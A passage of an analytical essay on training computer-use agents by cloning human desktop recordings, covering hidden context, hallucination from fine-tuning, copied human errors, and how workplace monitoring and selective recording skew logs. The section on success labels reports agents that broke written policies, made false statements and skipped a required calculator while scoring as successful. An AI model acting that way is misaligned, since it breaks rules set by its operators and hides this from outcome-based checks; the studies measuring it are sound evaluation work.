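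The team collected demonstrations in three ways and used each set to fine-tune the same kind of policy. In the first, the operator stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it with the correct arm. In the second, the operator saw only what the robot's camera showed, but already knew where the block was and again reached straight for it. In the third, the operator made the robot lean over until the block came into view, and only then chose an arm. The team then ran 30 trials of each policy.

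| How the operator found the block | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly | 50% | 33% |
| Knew the position beforehand | 53% | 40% |
| Searched with the robot's camera | 100% | 60% |

Choosing an arm at random would be correct half the time, so the first two policies were guessing. Every demonstration in both sets used the correct arm, but nothing in the recording explained the choice. The third policy chose correctly in all 30 trials, 47 points better than the second. The team's 95 percent interval for that difference is 27 to 64 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

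The rise in task completion from 40 to 60 percent is less certain, since with 30 trials per policy it could be luck. If a trial counted as a success only when the robot used the correct arm, the third policy was no better than the others at handling the block once it had chosen correctly. The search fixed the choice of arm but probably improved nothing else. The experiment also covers only one task and one policy model, and the team says some of its data-quality results rest on a single training run.

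The second condition is the most useful for office work. Restricting operators to the robot's own view had almost no effect, because they already knew the answer and had no reason to look for it. Many people recorded in passive logs are in the same position. A clerk with ten years' experience knows the payment limit for every supplier and never opens the policy page, while a new employee looks it up each time. On this evidence, an agent may learn more about where the limits come from by training on the new employee's recordings, even if the experienced clerk makes fewer mistakes.

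The robot team recommends removing needless detours from the data but keeping movements that gather information. This would be harder with office logs, because the conversion may already discard a visit to the policy page as redundant. The agent also couldn't find an approval given over the phone by clicking, unless somebody had written it down where the agent could look for it.

### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

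There is a rough parallel in how developers turn a base language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers. Some of these answers contain facts that the base model never learned. The model can't derive those facts from its earlier training, just as the office agent can't read a fare off a paper receipt, so fine-tuning rewards it for producing something plausible.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this by varying how many facts in the training answers the model already knew. They split each answer into claims and asked the base model five questions about each claim, twice per question. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers agreed with it often enough and rarely contradicted it. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They trained a model on each set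 and asked it for short biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims written | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The change in refusals is the most striking result, because all three sets contained the same number of refusals. The first set included answers only where the model's knowledge supported them, which probably made it easier for the model to learn to refuse when it lacked the knowledge to answer. The other two sets also included confident answers that went beyond its knowledge.

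The most careful model also wrote the fewest supported claims, and nearly half of its claims were still unsupported. Becker and colleagues tested only one small model and relied on automatic fact-checking. They also couldn't keep the answers equally long, and those in the first set contained more claims on average. Still, the experiment comes close to varying one thing at a time, and its result is what we would expect from the averaging argument.

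In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) favor a different explanation. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy held steady.

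Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause of this damage is interference, in which learning new names disturbs what the model has stored about similar ones. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena", which resemble real names such as Milan, and others with random codes for names. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by no more than 4 after training on the codes. If the model had simply picked up a habit of answering without knowledge, the codes should have done as much damage as the realistic names.

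That is good evidence about forgetting, but Becker and colleagues tested something different. Kaplan and colleagues count an error when the model gets wrong what it used to get right. They don't measure whether it becomes more willing to make up things it never knew, which is what an office agent does when it types a plausible fare. Both effects could be real, but the one Becker and colleagues tested is closer to the office agent's case.

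The parallel has limits. A fact about a person stays the same, so a model can eventually memorize it, but the approval of one invoice doesn't help it predict the next. Later training also seems to help language models. Becker and colleagues examined public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that refusals on the biography test rose from 9 after fine-tuning to 229 after two further stages of training. The share of the remaining claims that were supported rose from 31 to 52 percent. An agent would need a comparable stage that rewarded it for stopping when it lacked information.

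### What longer recordings supply

Some context is hidden only because the agent's input is too short. If the approval came by email that morning, the log contains it but the last few screenshots don't. Giving the policy a longer history narrows p(u|h), the range of contexts that fit its input. If a longer history revealed the approval status of 60 percent of the invoices and left the rest at even odds, the agent would handle 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 percent, correctly, up from 50 percent.

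In an example from Shaikh and colleagues' work on predicting next actions, a person was switching between a cricket match and a dashboard that tracks the training of a machine-learning model. The better of two printed predictions correctly included leaving full-screen video, checking the dashboard and returning to the match. But it also included skipping forward on the video's timeline, when the person actually clicked a thumbnail under "Key Moments". The history shows a habit of alternating between two tabs, but it usually doesn't show what caught the person's eye.

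Longer inputs also cover only a limited period. FDM-1's input is long enough to include an email from the past hour but not a rule the clerk learned two years ago. Each extra hour adds more of the agent's own actions, which a cloned policy may mistake for evidence, as Swamy and colleagues' cheetah experiment suggests.

Some evidence of what the person knew enters the log only after the decision. A clerk might pay an invoice and type "approved by phone" into a notes field the next day. A developer could use that note to label the earlier payment, much as an inverse dynamics model uses later frames to identify a keystroke. The label would help explain the clerk's behavior, but no such note exists yet when the agent handles a new invoice. A policy trained with the label as input would learn to depend on information it won't have.

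Longer recordings also miss context that never reached the recorded computer, such as phone calls, paper receipts, in-person conversations and activity on a second device. They have gaps wherever employees paused the recording. A company could collect more kinds of data, such as call audio, but many employees would object, and the data would still not include what a clerk remembers.

The log also does not show where the important gaps are. Employees who split taxi fares between "Travel" and "Other" were following different habits, while clerks who began payment on half their invoices were mostly following instructions. In both cases, the log contains near-identical screens followed by different actions. An agent could learn to ask whenever its probabilities are evenly split, but it would then also ask whether to use the menu or the keyboard shortcut. The developer would have to ask the clerks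 which splits reflect something the agent needs to know.

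## Which human errors and shortcuts are copied

Even a log that showed everything people were responding to would include their mistakes. Cloning trains the agent to reproduce typos and correct entries alike, but the agent picks up only some of people's errors and bad habits. Which ones it picks up depends mainly on whether people go wrong in the same way on the same screens, and on how the agent chooses actions from the probabilities it has learned.

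### Four kinds of flaw

An agent can sample from its learned probabilities, which reproduces the proportions in the log, or always take the most probable action. The examples and figures in this table are invented.

| Flaw | Desktop example | If the agent samples | If it takes the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Typing 64.20 for 46.20, or a similar typo, on 1 form in 50 | Slips on about 1 form in 50 | Almost never slips |
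| Inefficient route | Switching to the email tab and back for no reason | Detours about as often as people do | Always or never detours at a given point |
| Shared bad practice | Approving an invoice without the required look at the contract, as 80 percent of staff do | Skips the check 80 percent of the time | Always skips it |
| Shortcut that depends on circumstances | Reusing last month's file unless the template has changed | Reuses it about as often as people do, but sometimes in the wrong months | Always reuses it |

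Staff can safely reuse last month's file because they know whether the template has changed. The habit becomes a flaw only when an agent learns to reuse the file regardless of whether the template has changed.

### Slips and the majority vote

Suppose eleven people each choose wrongly between two buttons 20 percent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that six or more of them are wrong together is

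Σ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012, summing from k = 6 to 11

so their majority errs about 1.2 percent of the time. A network trained on many such decisions gives the right button a probability near 0.8, and an agent that always takes the most probable action will nearly always press it. But if 80 percent of staff share a bad shortcut, the same rule makes the agent take the shortcut every time.

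Developers control how often the agent takes less probable actions with a setting called the temperature, τ. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to π(a|o) raised to the power 1/τ, where π(a|o) is the probability it learned for action a when it observes o. At τ = 1 it samples from the learned probabilities. At τ = 0.5 an 80–20 split between two actions becomes 94–6, and near zero the agent almost always takes the most probable action.

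*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a low temperature can make a clone better than anyone it learned from. The paper proved that this can't happen at τ = 1 if all the experts face the same situations. The clone's action probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. At a low temperature, the clone favors the experts' most common choice in each situation, so it can beat the best expert if those choices are better on the whole than that expert's.

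One experiment trained networks on human chess games from the website Lichess, with a cap on the ratings of the players in each training set. The networks were given only the list of moves, not the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level.

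For the weakest of the three networks, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, averaged over the positions it met. Most of the gain came from a few positions. We would expect this if weak players choose reasonable moves until they blunder, and different players blunder differently. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, so it removes only the errors on which they differ. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed to improve because stronger players disagree less, and the recorded moves of stronger players did vary less in common positions.

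It only removes errors. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond those of a human expert. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes an agent that surpasses its experts on games and simulated robots, but it does so by exploring the environment for itself, which cloning from a log doesn't include.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a model can learn the right answer even when most of its sources get it wrong. They simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each knowing a fixed share of the facts and holding random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a small language model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at zero temperature. The experts' false beliefs differed, so the right answer only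 had to be more common than any single wrong one.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and then the vote can fail. A model can still do well if experts produce most of the data about their subject. Offices partly meet this condition, since payroll staff perform most of the actions on payroll screens. But each recorded action counts as a vote, so a clerk who handles 60 percent of the invoices outvotes everyone else, whether or not that clerk is the most careful.

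The vote also works only if the data contains several human decisions on screens that the network treats as the same. In chess, most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the network has to learn from similar ones. Office screens vary too, with different names and amounts on every form. A network that memorizes individual screens will copy the mistakes people made on them, and *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes cloning as prone to overfitting noisy demonstrations in this way.

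Long tasks make the problem harder. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who follows a good policy but slips with probability η at each step. The favorable guarantee for log loss covers only matching this expert with the slips included. To match the expert without the slips, a developer who has only recordings may need a number of recordings proportional to (1 − η)^−(T+2) for tasks of T steps. With a 2 percent slip rate, that factor is about 3 for 50 steps, 59 for 200 and 25,000 for 500. It grows roughly because the developer needs recordings that contain no slips, and these become rarer as tasks get longer.

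This is a worst case. Someone who corrects a typo usually carries on as if it had never happened, so the rest of the recording is still useful. But the result is a good reason not to assume that slips will average out in a reasonably large log. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that the exponential growth disappears if the developer can ask the same error-prone expert what to do in the situations the agent reaches in its own runs.

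A low temperature has drawbacks too. One of Wang and colleagues' OpenCUA agents completed 20.1 percent of OSWorld tasks on a single attempt at a temperature of zero, and 18.4 percent at 0.1. But when given 16 attempts at each task, it solved slightly more of them at 0.1. Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 1 for their agents in *SCUBA*, a set of 300 test tasks in Salesforce's customer-management software. Some of the models allowed no other setting, and the researchers also found that it kept agents from getting stuck on particular pages.

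### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Chess also provides the best evidence that a network can learn human mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of a network called Maia, each on games by players of one skill level. Maia predicts a person's next move without searching ahead for the best one. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on.

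Each of the nine versions must therefore have learned some habits of its own level, probably including characteristic mistakes. If weaker players chose the same moves as stronger ones with random slips added, all nine versions would tend to favor the same moves, and it would matter little which one a researcher used. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder.

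*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia matches the human move more than half the time, although a player has over 30 legal moves on average. The paper also tests for known human biases by comparing Maia with Leela, a much stronger chess program, in positions where the two disagree. Maia seemed to show most of the biases examined. For instance, it made fewer moves along the sides of the board than Leela did. But it did not avoid backward moves, which people are thought to neglect.

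Later models predict human moves even better. *Maia-2* (2024) uses one network for all skill levels and takes both players' ratings into account. It predicted moves better than the original Maia models at most levels of move quality. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 percent improvement over Maia.

A vote therefore removes random chess mistakes but keeps the ones that many players share. Office mistakes are probably similar. Mistyped digits vary from person to person, but many employees who are used to writing the day first will make the same mistake in a date box where the month goes first. They will all enter May 4 as April 5, and an agent will learn this as readily as anything else about the form.

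An agent might also learn that some people make more mistakes than others. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal state of one of their networks partly reflected who was playing. In an office log, careless or tired staff presumably make more slips. If an agent has learned this, a few slips in its own recent history could make further slips more likely. This is speculation, but a developer could test it by adding slips to the history and leaving the current screen unchanged.

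### Detours in robot demonstrations

The best measurement of copied inefficiency comes from robotics. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested a task in which a robot's right arm picks up and places a block and its left arm then does the same. The team trained four models on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent contained pauses and detours. Wrist paths in these inefficient demonstrations were 33 percent longer than in the clean ones, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was about 1.8 times as high.

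| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk of the trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to finish (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

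Between the cleanest set of demonstrations and the most contaminated one, the average demonstrated path grew by 0.215 meters and the policy's path grew by 0.194 meters. The policy therefore reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance but only about 45 percent of the extra jerk. It also took 29 percent longer to finish. Its average speed while moving hardly changed, so the extra time came mainly from the longer path and more waiting.

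The policy did not copy the errors exactly. Pauses longer than 0.3 seconds did not increase steadily with the share of contaminated demonstrations, but the policy reversed direction about three times as often per meter in the worst case as in the clean one. Even at 20 percent contamination, when its jerk had barely risen, its speed at the end of one planned group of movements no longer matched well with its speed at the start of the next.

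The results for path and jerk likely differ because small jolts vary between demonstrations and partly cancel, while a detour keeps the arm off course for longer. The 90 and 45 percent figures come from one task and one policy model, which is not enough to establish them as general. The direction of the result is more believable, since smoothing a network's output does not necessarily shorten the arm's route.

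### Detours in software

Most computer-use data has little that corresponds to jerk, because the conversion discards pointer paths and pauses. It keeps the sequence of clicks, which corresponds to the path that the robot copied faithfully, so an agent cloned from clicks could copy inefficient routes just as faithfully. However, the majority vote matters more for an office agent, because the agent either opens the email tab or doesn't, whereas a robot can make a detour slightly shorter.

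An agent cloned from logs can skip a detour that most people take. Suppose 70 of 100 employees switch to the email tab and back once before pasting a figure into a spreadsheet. Those 70 see the spreadsheet twice, so the log contains 170 visits to that screen, of which 70 lead to the email tab and 100 lead to pasting. An agent that sees only the current screen and takes the most probable action will paste at once. An agent that also sees its recent history can distinguish a first visit from a second. Because 70 percent of employees switch tabs on their first visit, this agent will make the detour every time. Longer histories help when the current screen doesn't show all the relevant context, but they can also lead an agent to copy a pointless habit.

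Dai and colleagues saw an agent copy an inefficient route in Salesforce, a real business application. They recorded annotators completing tasks, had a language model turn the recordings into short written plans, and included these plans in the agents' instructions. In one task, the agent had to reach the Reports page. It clicked the "Reports" tab when it had no plan, but when given one it opened a menu called the App Launcher, typed "Reports" and clicked the result, because the annotator had done so. The annotator had learned that route from Salesforce's online tutorial.

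Dai and colleagues describe the human demonstrations as correct but not necessarily optimal. Annotators had to pass a test, a fixed list of allowed actions kept out stray clicks, and reviewers checked the results. These precautions help prevent slips, but they don't stop an annotator from taking a longer route than necessary when every step does something useful.

The demonstrations still helped both agents complete more tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet, using a mouse and keyboard, completed 27 percent of tasks without them and 48 percent with them, in slightly fewer steps on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a browser interface, rose from 31 to 46 percent but used about four more steps per task. The extra steps may come partly from longer routes and partly from the agent no longer giving up early.

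The experiment shows that an agent capable of taking a one-click route can switch to a longer one after seeing a person take it. None of these agents trained on the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure how often cloning would produce the same detour.

Longer routes take more time and can also make an agent more likely to fail. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to reopen a closed browser tab. In some runs it pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, and in others it used the history menu, which takes many more steps. They list this kind of variation as one reason the same agent succeeds in one run and fails in another, since harder routes give it more chances to make a mistake.

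### Shortcuts that are usually right

Suppose that last month's file can be reused in 19 months out of 20, and that staff always notice when the template has changed and start a new file. An agent that ignores the template and takes the most probable action will always reuse the old file, so it will be wrong in the 5 percent of months when the template changes. If it instead samples actions as often as staff took them, it will be wrong in 9.5 percent of months on average, because it will also sometimes start a new file when the old one would have worked.

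If a notice on the screen announces the new template, the agent can learn the exception, but doing so barely reduces the training loss. A policy that ignores the notice and gives reuse a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20 on this decision, compared with zero for a perfect policy. If the report takes 400 recorded actions, learning the exception lowers the average loss by only 0.0005 per action, which is less than the network could gain by predicting scrolling slightly better.

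More recordings should eventually help in this case, though they would not help with a check that most staff skip. If staff hear about the new template in a meeting instead, the condition is hidden context and more recordings won't help. Whether the condition is recorded or hidden, a reviewer who looks for mistakes in the log will find none, because the employees made the right choice every month.

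### Mistaken steps in computer-use data

Recent projects that check human recordings for mistakes mostly look for mistakes of execution. *UI-Mate* (2026) uses recordings of real workflows and warns that they may contain inconsistent labels and recording faults. It checks whether the person finished the task and whether each action matches the visible change on the screen. It replaces frames that give away a click or show a half-loaded page and adds written reasoning, but it leaves the person's recorded actions unchanged. An employee's poor choice would therefore stay in the data if it had the expected effect on the screen.

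OpenCUA's reflector goes further and keeps steps it labels faulty out of training. *CUARewardBench* (2025) reprints the reflector's instructions, which define a redundant step as one that is unnecessary or unrelated to the task, such as opening an irrelevant application or scrolling needlessly. They classify a step as incorrect if it did not produce the expected change or if the action does not match its description.

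By these definitions, the reflector should catch a pointless trip to the email tab. It might catch 64.20 typed for 46.20 if one of its screenshots shows the receipt. Otherwise, the step would look correct because the number appears in the box as expected. The App Launcher route would probably pass, since each step leads toward the Reports page. A skipped check is even harder to catch because the reflector judges only the steps that people took.

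Removing all mistakes would also remove the examples of recovery that agents need. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) therefore adds wrong actions and their corrections to successful recordings. No one appears to have published a breakdown by type of the mistakes in passive office logs, so it is hard to say how many a filter for faulty steps would catch.

### Shortcuts that success labels miss

A success label, like a score based on the final screenshot, usually doesn't reflect the steps the agent took. It therefore misses safeguards that only involve reading, such as comparing an invoice with a contract.

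Labeling runs by their later consequences would do little to filter out skipped checks. Suppose one invoice in 200 is fraudulent, a fraud check always catches it, and 80 percent of staff skip the check. A clerk who skips it makes the right payment 99.5 percent of the time. If the developer kept only the runs that turned out well, the share of runs without the check would fall from 80 percent to 79.9 percent.

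*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how many faults remain in agent runs labelled successful. It used a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline under written policies. The benchmark mainly scores the outcome, so the researchers had GPT-5 check each successful run for broken policies, false statements, and customer requests that the agent had ignored or misread.

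| Agent | Shop: successes | Shop: successes without violations | Airline: successes | Airline: successes without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successful runs included at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only outcomes counted, but lower when violations counted too. GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as the others, which is a weakness. The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent, but this review would not have found violations that GPT-5 missed.

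Not all of these violations were skipped safeguards. In the airline tasks, actions that broke a policy were 24 to 35 percent of the errors, depending on the agent. Many of the others were false statements about the rules or the customer's booking. The experiment doesn't show where the agents learned to make these errors, so it is evidence about success labels, not about cloning.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on a newer version of the same benchmark and found 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator that its instructions required. In one example, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, so the outcome didn't show that it had skipped the tool. Agents far more often broke a rule against sending a message and using a tool in the same turn, which probably did little harm.

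Both methods compare the agent's behavior with written rules. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect violations of the unwritten norms that experienced staff follow.

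## How monitoring changes the behavior that is recorded

A log can also misrepresent how people normally work, because people may act differently when they know a program is recording them, and some of what they do never enters the log.

### Studies of monitored workers

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly to find out whether it makes people more productive. Two meta-analyses pool their results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combines 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples. The table shows the correlation between monitoring and each outcome. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The brackets give 95 percent intervals.

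| Outcome | 2020 meta-analysis | 2022 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or breaking rules | Not reported | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. If half of a workforce were monitored and behavior followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored employee breaks more rules than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. The effect also varies widely between workplaces. Based on Siegel and colleagues' estimate of that variation, monitoring would be associated with less counterproductive behavior in nearly three out of ten settings.

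The underlying studies don't closely resemble modern office work. Most took place in call centers or laboratories, and half date from 2009 or earlier. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Employees or their coworkers reported the counterproductive behavior, and they may not have done so accurately.

Monitoring could change what a cloned agent learns even if its average effect on performance is near zero, because the agent learns from the particular actions people take, not from their total output. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian, which found that employees concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest. Such a shift could change the mix of actions in the log without changing total output.

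Single, visible actions can change much more. *Who Is in the Room?*, a 2026 paper on AI recording in pediatric emergency care, cites a finding that clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. Siegel and colleagues left hand-hygiene studies out of their meta-analysis because hand washing is one well-defined behavior, unlike a whole job, so their averages would not show such an effect.

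### Monitoring and rule-breaking

The best-known claim that monitoring backfires comes from Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. In their survey of more than 100 U.S. employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could mean that employers monitor people they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They assigned everyone a series of tasks, told half the group that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were being monitored cheated more.

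Thiel and colleagues explain the cheating by arguing that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and hold whoever is watching more responsible. Treating participants respectfully and paying them the promised reward reduced the cheating. The article gives no effect sizes, and it is not independent of the evidence in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, which includes a 2021 study by Thiel's group.

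Other studies report mixed effects. In a field experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* found that monitoring made workers less punctual and improved the quality of their work only when the incentives were harsh. It did not affect theft, which about 10 percent of participants committed. By contrast, *The Invisible Eye?* links more frequent assessment to better call quality, and *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) links monitoring to better performance among 223 employees in China.

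The reason for the monitoring may explain part of this disagreement. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024), performance fell and deviant behavior rose when supervisors used monitoring for control. The closest match to recording for AI training is Ravid and colleagues' category of administrative and safety monitoring, which includes filming people to understand how a job is done. This kind of monitoring had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance, compared with −0.05 for monitoring with no stated purpose, although the intervals overlap.

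But all of Ravid and colleagues' studies date from 2019 or earlier, so they probably include few people, if any, who thought they were teaching software to do their jobs. Such people might work to rule or try to show the software what they think it should learn. Research on job applications provides some evidence for the second possibility. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe AI values that. The effect may be weaker for employees whose recordings only train a model, since they have less to gain from making a good impression.

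### When a score rewards motion

Monitoring probably distorts behavior most when it produces a score that affects people's pay or access to work. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes doing freelance work for an AI-training site that required tracking software. The software treated mouse movement as a sign of work, and workers who scored below 65 percent risked having their access to tasks restricted. Since much of the work involved reading and watching video, Salomons began habitually moving the mouse while reading and between typed sentences. Salomons also stopped accepting tasks that required reading or watching clips, because they lowered the score no matter how well Salomons did them.

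This is one person's account, and nothing in it suggests that anyone trained an agent on the recordings. But suppose someone nudges the mouse every five seconds during ten minutes of reading, and the task itself takes 20 clicks and bursts of typing. Then 120 of the 140 recorded actions serve only to raise the activity score. A model like FDM-1, which predicts pointer movement in every frame, would learn from this recording that people fidget with the mouse while reading. Software that merges raw events into clicks and keystrokes, like OpenCUA's, would drop most of the fidgeting, but neither approach could recover the reading tasks that Salomons had stopped taking.

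Scoring employees on real work can also distort that work. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. She often needed an interpreter and had to review medical histories before adjusting prescriptions. If her colleagues responded to the same pressure by asking fewer questions, an agent cloned from their recordings would ask fewer too. Developers could not correct this by filtering the log, as they might with mouse fidgeting, because the missing questions were never recorded.

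### What selective recording does to the probabilities

Even if monitoring changed nobody's behavior, a model could learn only from the part that was recorded. It would estimate p(a|o, recorded) instead of p(a|o), and the two are related by

p(a|o, recorded) = p(a|o) × p(recorded|a,o) / p(recorded|o)

If every action on a given screen is equally likely to be recorded, the log shows those actions in the right proportions, though it has fewer examples of some screens. If people are more likely to stop the recorder before certain actions, the proportions are wrong, and a larger log collected under the same conditions will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong proportions.

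Suppose an office does 100 tasks, 10 of them sensitive, such as sending someone's medical records. Staff can pause the recorder, as Meta's staff eventually could, and they do so for 8 of the 10 sensitive tasks. The log then contains 92 tasks, 2 of them sensitive, so the sensitive share falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Suppose also that staff double-check the recipient in 9 of the 10 sensitive tasks and in 20 percent of the ordinary ones. The middle column below assumes that pausing is unrelated to checking. The last column assumes that the careful staff are also the ones who remember to pause, so the log includes the one unchecked sensitive task but only one of the nine checked ones.

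| | All 100 tasks | Log, if pausing is unrelated to checking | Log, if careful staff pause more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive share of tasks | 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Recipient checked, sensitive tasks | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Recipient checked, all tasks | 27% | 21.5% | 20.7% |

In the middle column, an agent that can recognize a sensitive task from the screen should still learn to check the recipient 90 percent of the time, but it has a fifth as many examples to learn from, and they contribute very little to its training loss. If the screen doesn't show that the task is sensitive, the agent will check about 21.5 percent of the time on all tasks. Most of that shortfall comes from the hidden context rather than the pausing, because an agent cloned from all 100 tasks would still check only 27 percent of the time.

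The error in the last column is worse, because even an agent that recognizes every sensitive task will check only half of them. A developer who knew how often staff paused the recorder could count each recorded sensitive task five times, which would restore the sensitive share to 10 percent. This would correct the middle column but leave the last at 50 percent. Correcting the last column would require knowing how careful people were while the recorder was off.

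### Lists, exemptions and redaction

If monitoring software records only an approved list of applications, the log should keep roughly the right proportions of behavior within those applications, because the filter depends only on which application is on screen. The main drawback is that the agent never sees the other applications, and real tasks move between listed and unlisted ones. If an employee checks a salary in an unlisted personnel system and types it into a listed spreadsheet, the log shows the number being typed but not where it came from.

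Exemptions from monitoring and job types affect whose work is recorded. Lawyers, personnel officers and others who handle confidential material are likely to have the best claim to an exemption, and may also have the strictest habits. If they are exempt, an agent that later drafts a dismissal letter would have learned to write letters only from other staff.

Redacting part of a screen can remove the reason for an action while leaving the action in the log. Suppose 10 percent of customers have notes that mention an illness, and a clerk waives late fees for 80 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. If the developer deletes the health information without marking the deletion, the two groups' screens look the same, and the agent learns to waive 12.5 percent of fees whether or not the customer is ill.

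If the developer covers the health information with a black box instead, the agent can learn to waive the fee whenever it sees a box. Like the brake light, the developer's box doesn't cause the clerk's decisions, but it predicts them well, both in training and on held-out recordings redacted the same way. In use, however, the agent sees the original notes without boxes, so it may waive the fee only 5 percent of the time, even for ill customers.

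### What Outlier is alleged to record

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts and rate chatbot answers. Scale AI, a data company partly owned by Meta, runs the platform. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports an allegation that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, including their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of a whole session. If this is right, the file would be detailed enough to resemble the logs used for cloning.

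Scale AI called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate, and said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Regulators had not ruled on the complaints by early November.

The company does acknowledge a separate tool that records screens. According to Outlier's notice, as summarized in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the tool captures an image about once a minute on monitored projects and sometimes records video. Workers who refuse it can't do paid sessions on those projects. Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it says it does not use contributors' personal data to train customers' models.

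The complaints are therefore not evidence that anyone has cloned an agent from Outlier's workers. If someone tried, though, the retention rule would produce a very skewed dataset. After a week, the only images left would come from sessions the company had chosen to investigate, and none would come from people who had refused monitoring.

### From changed people to changed agents

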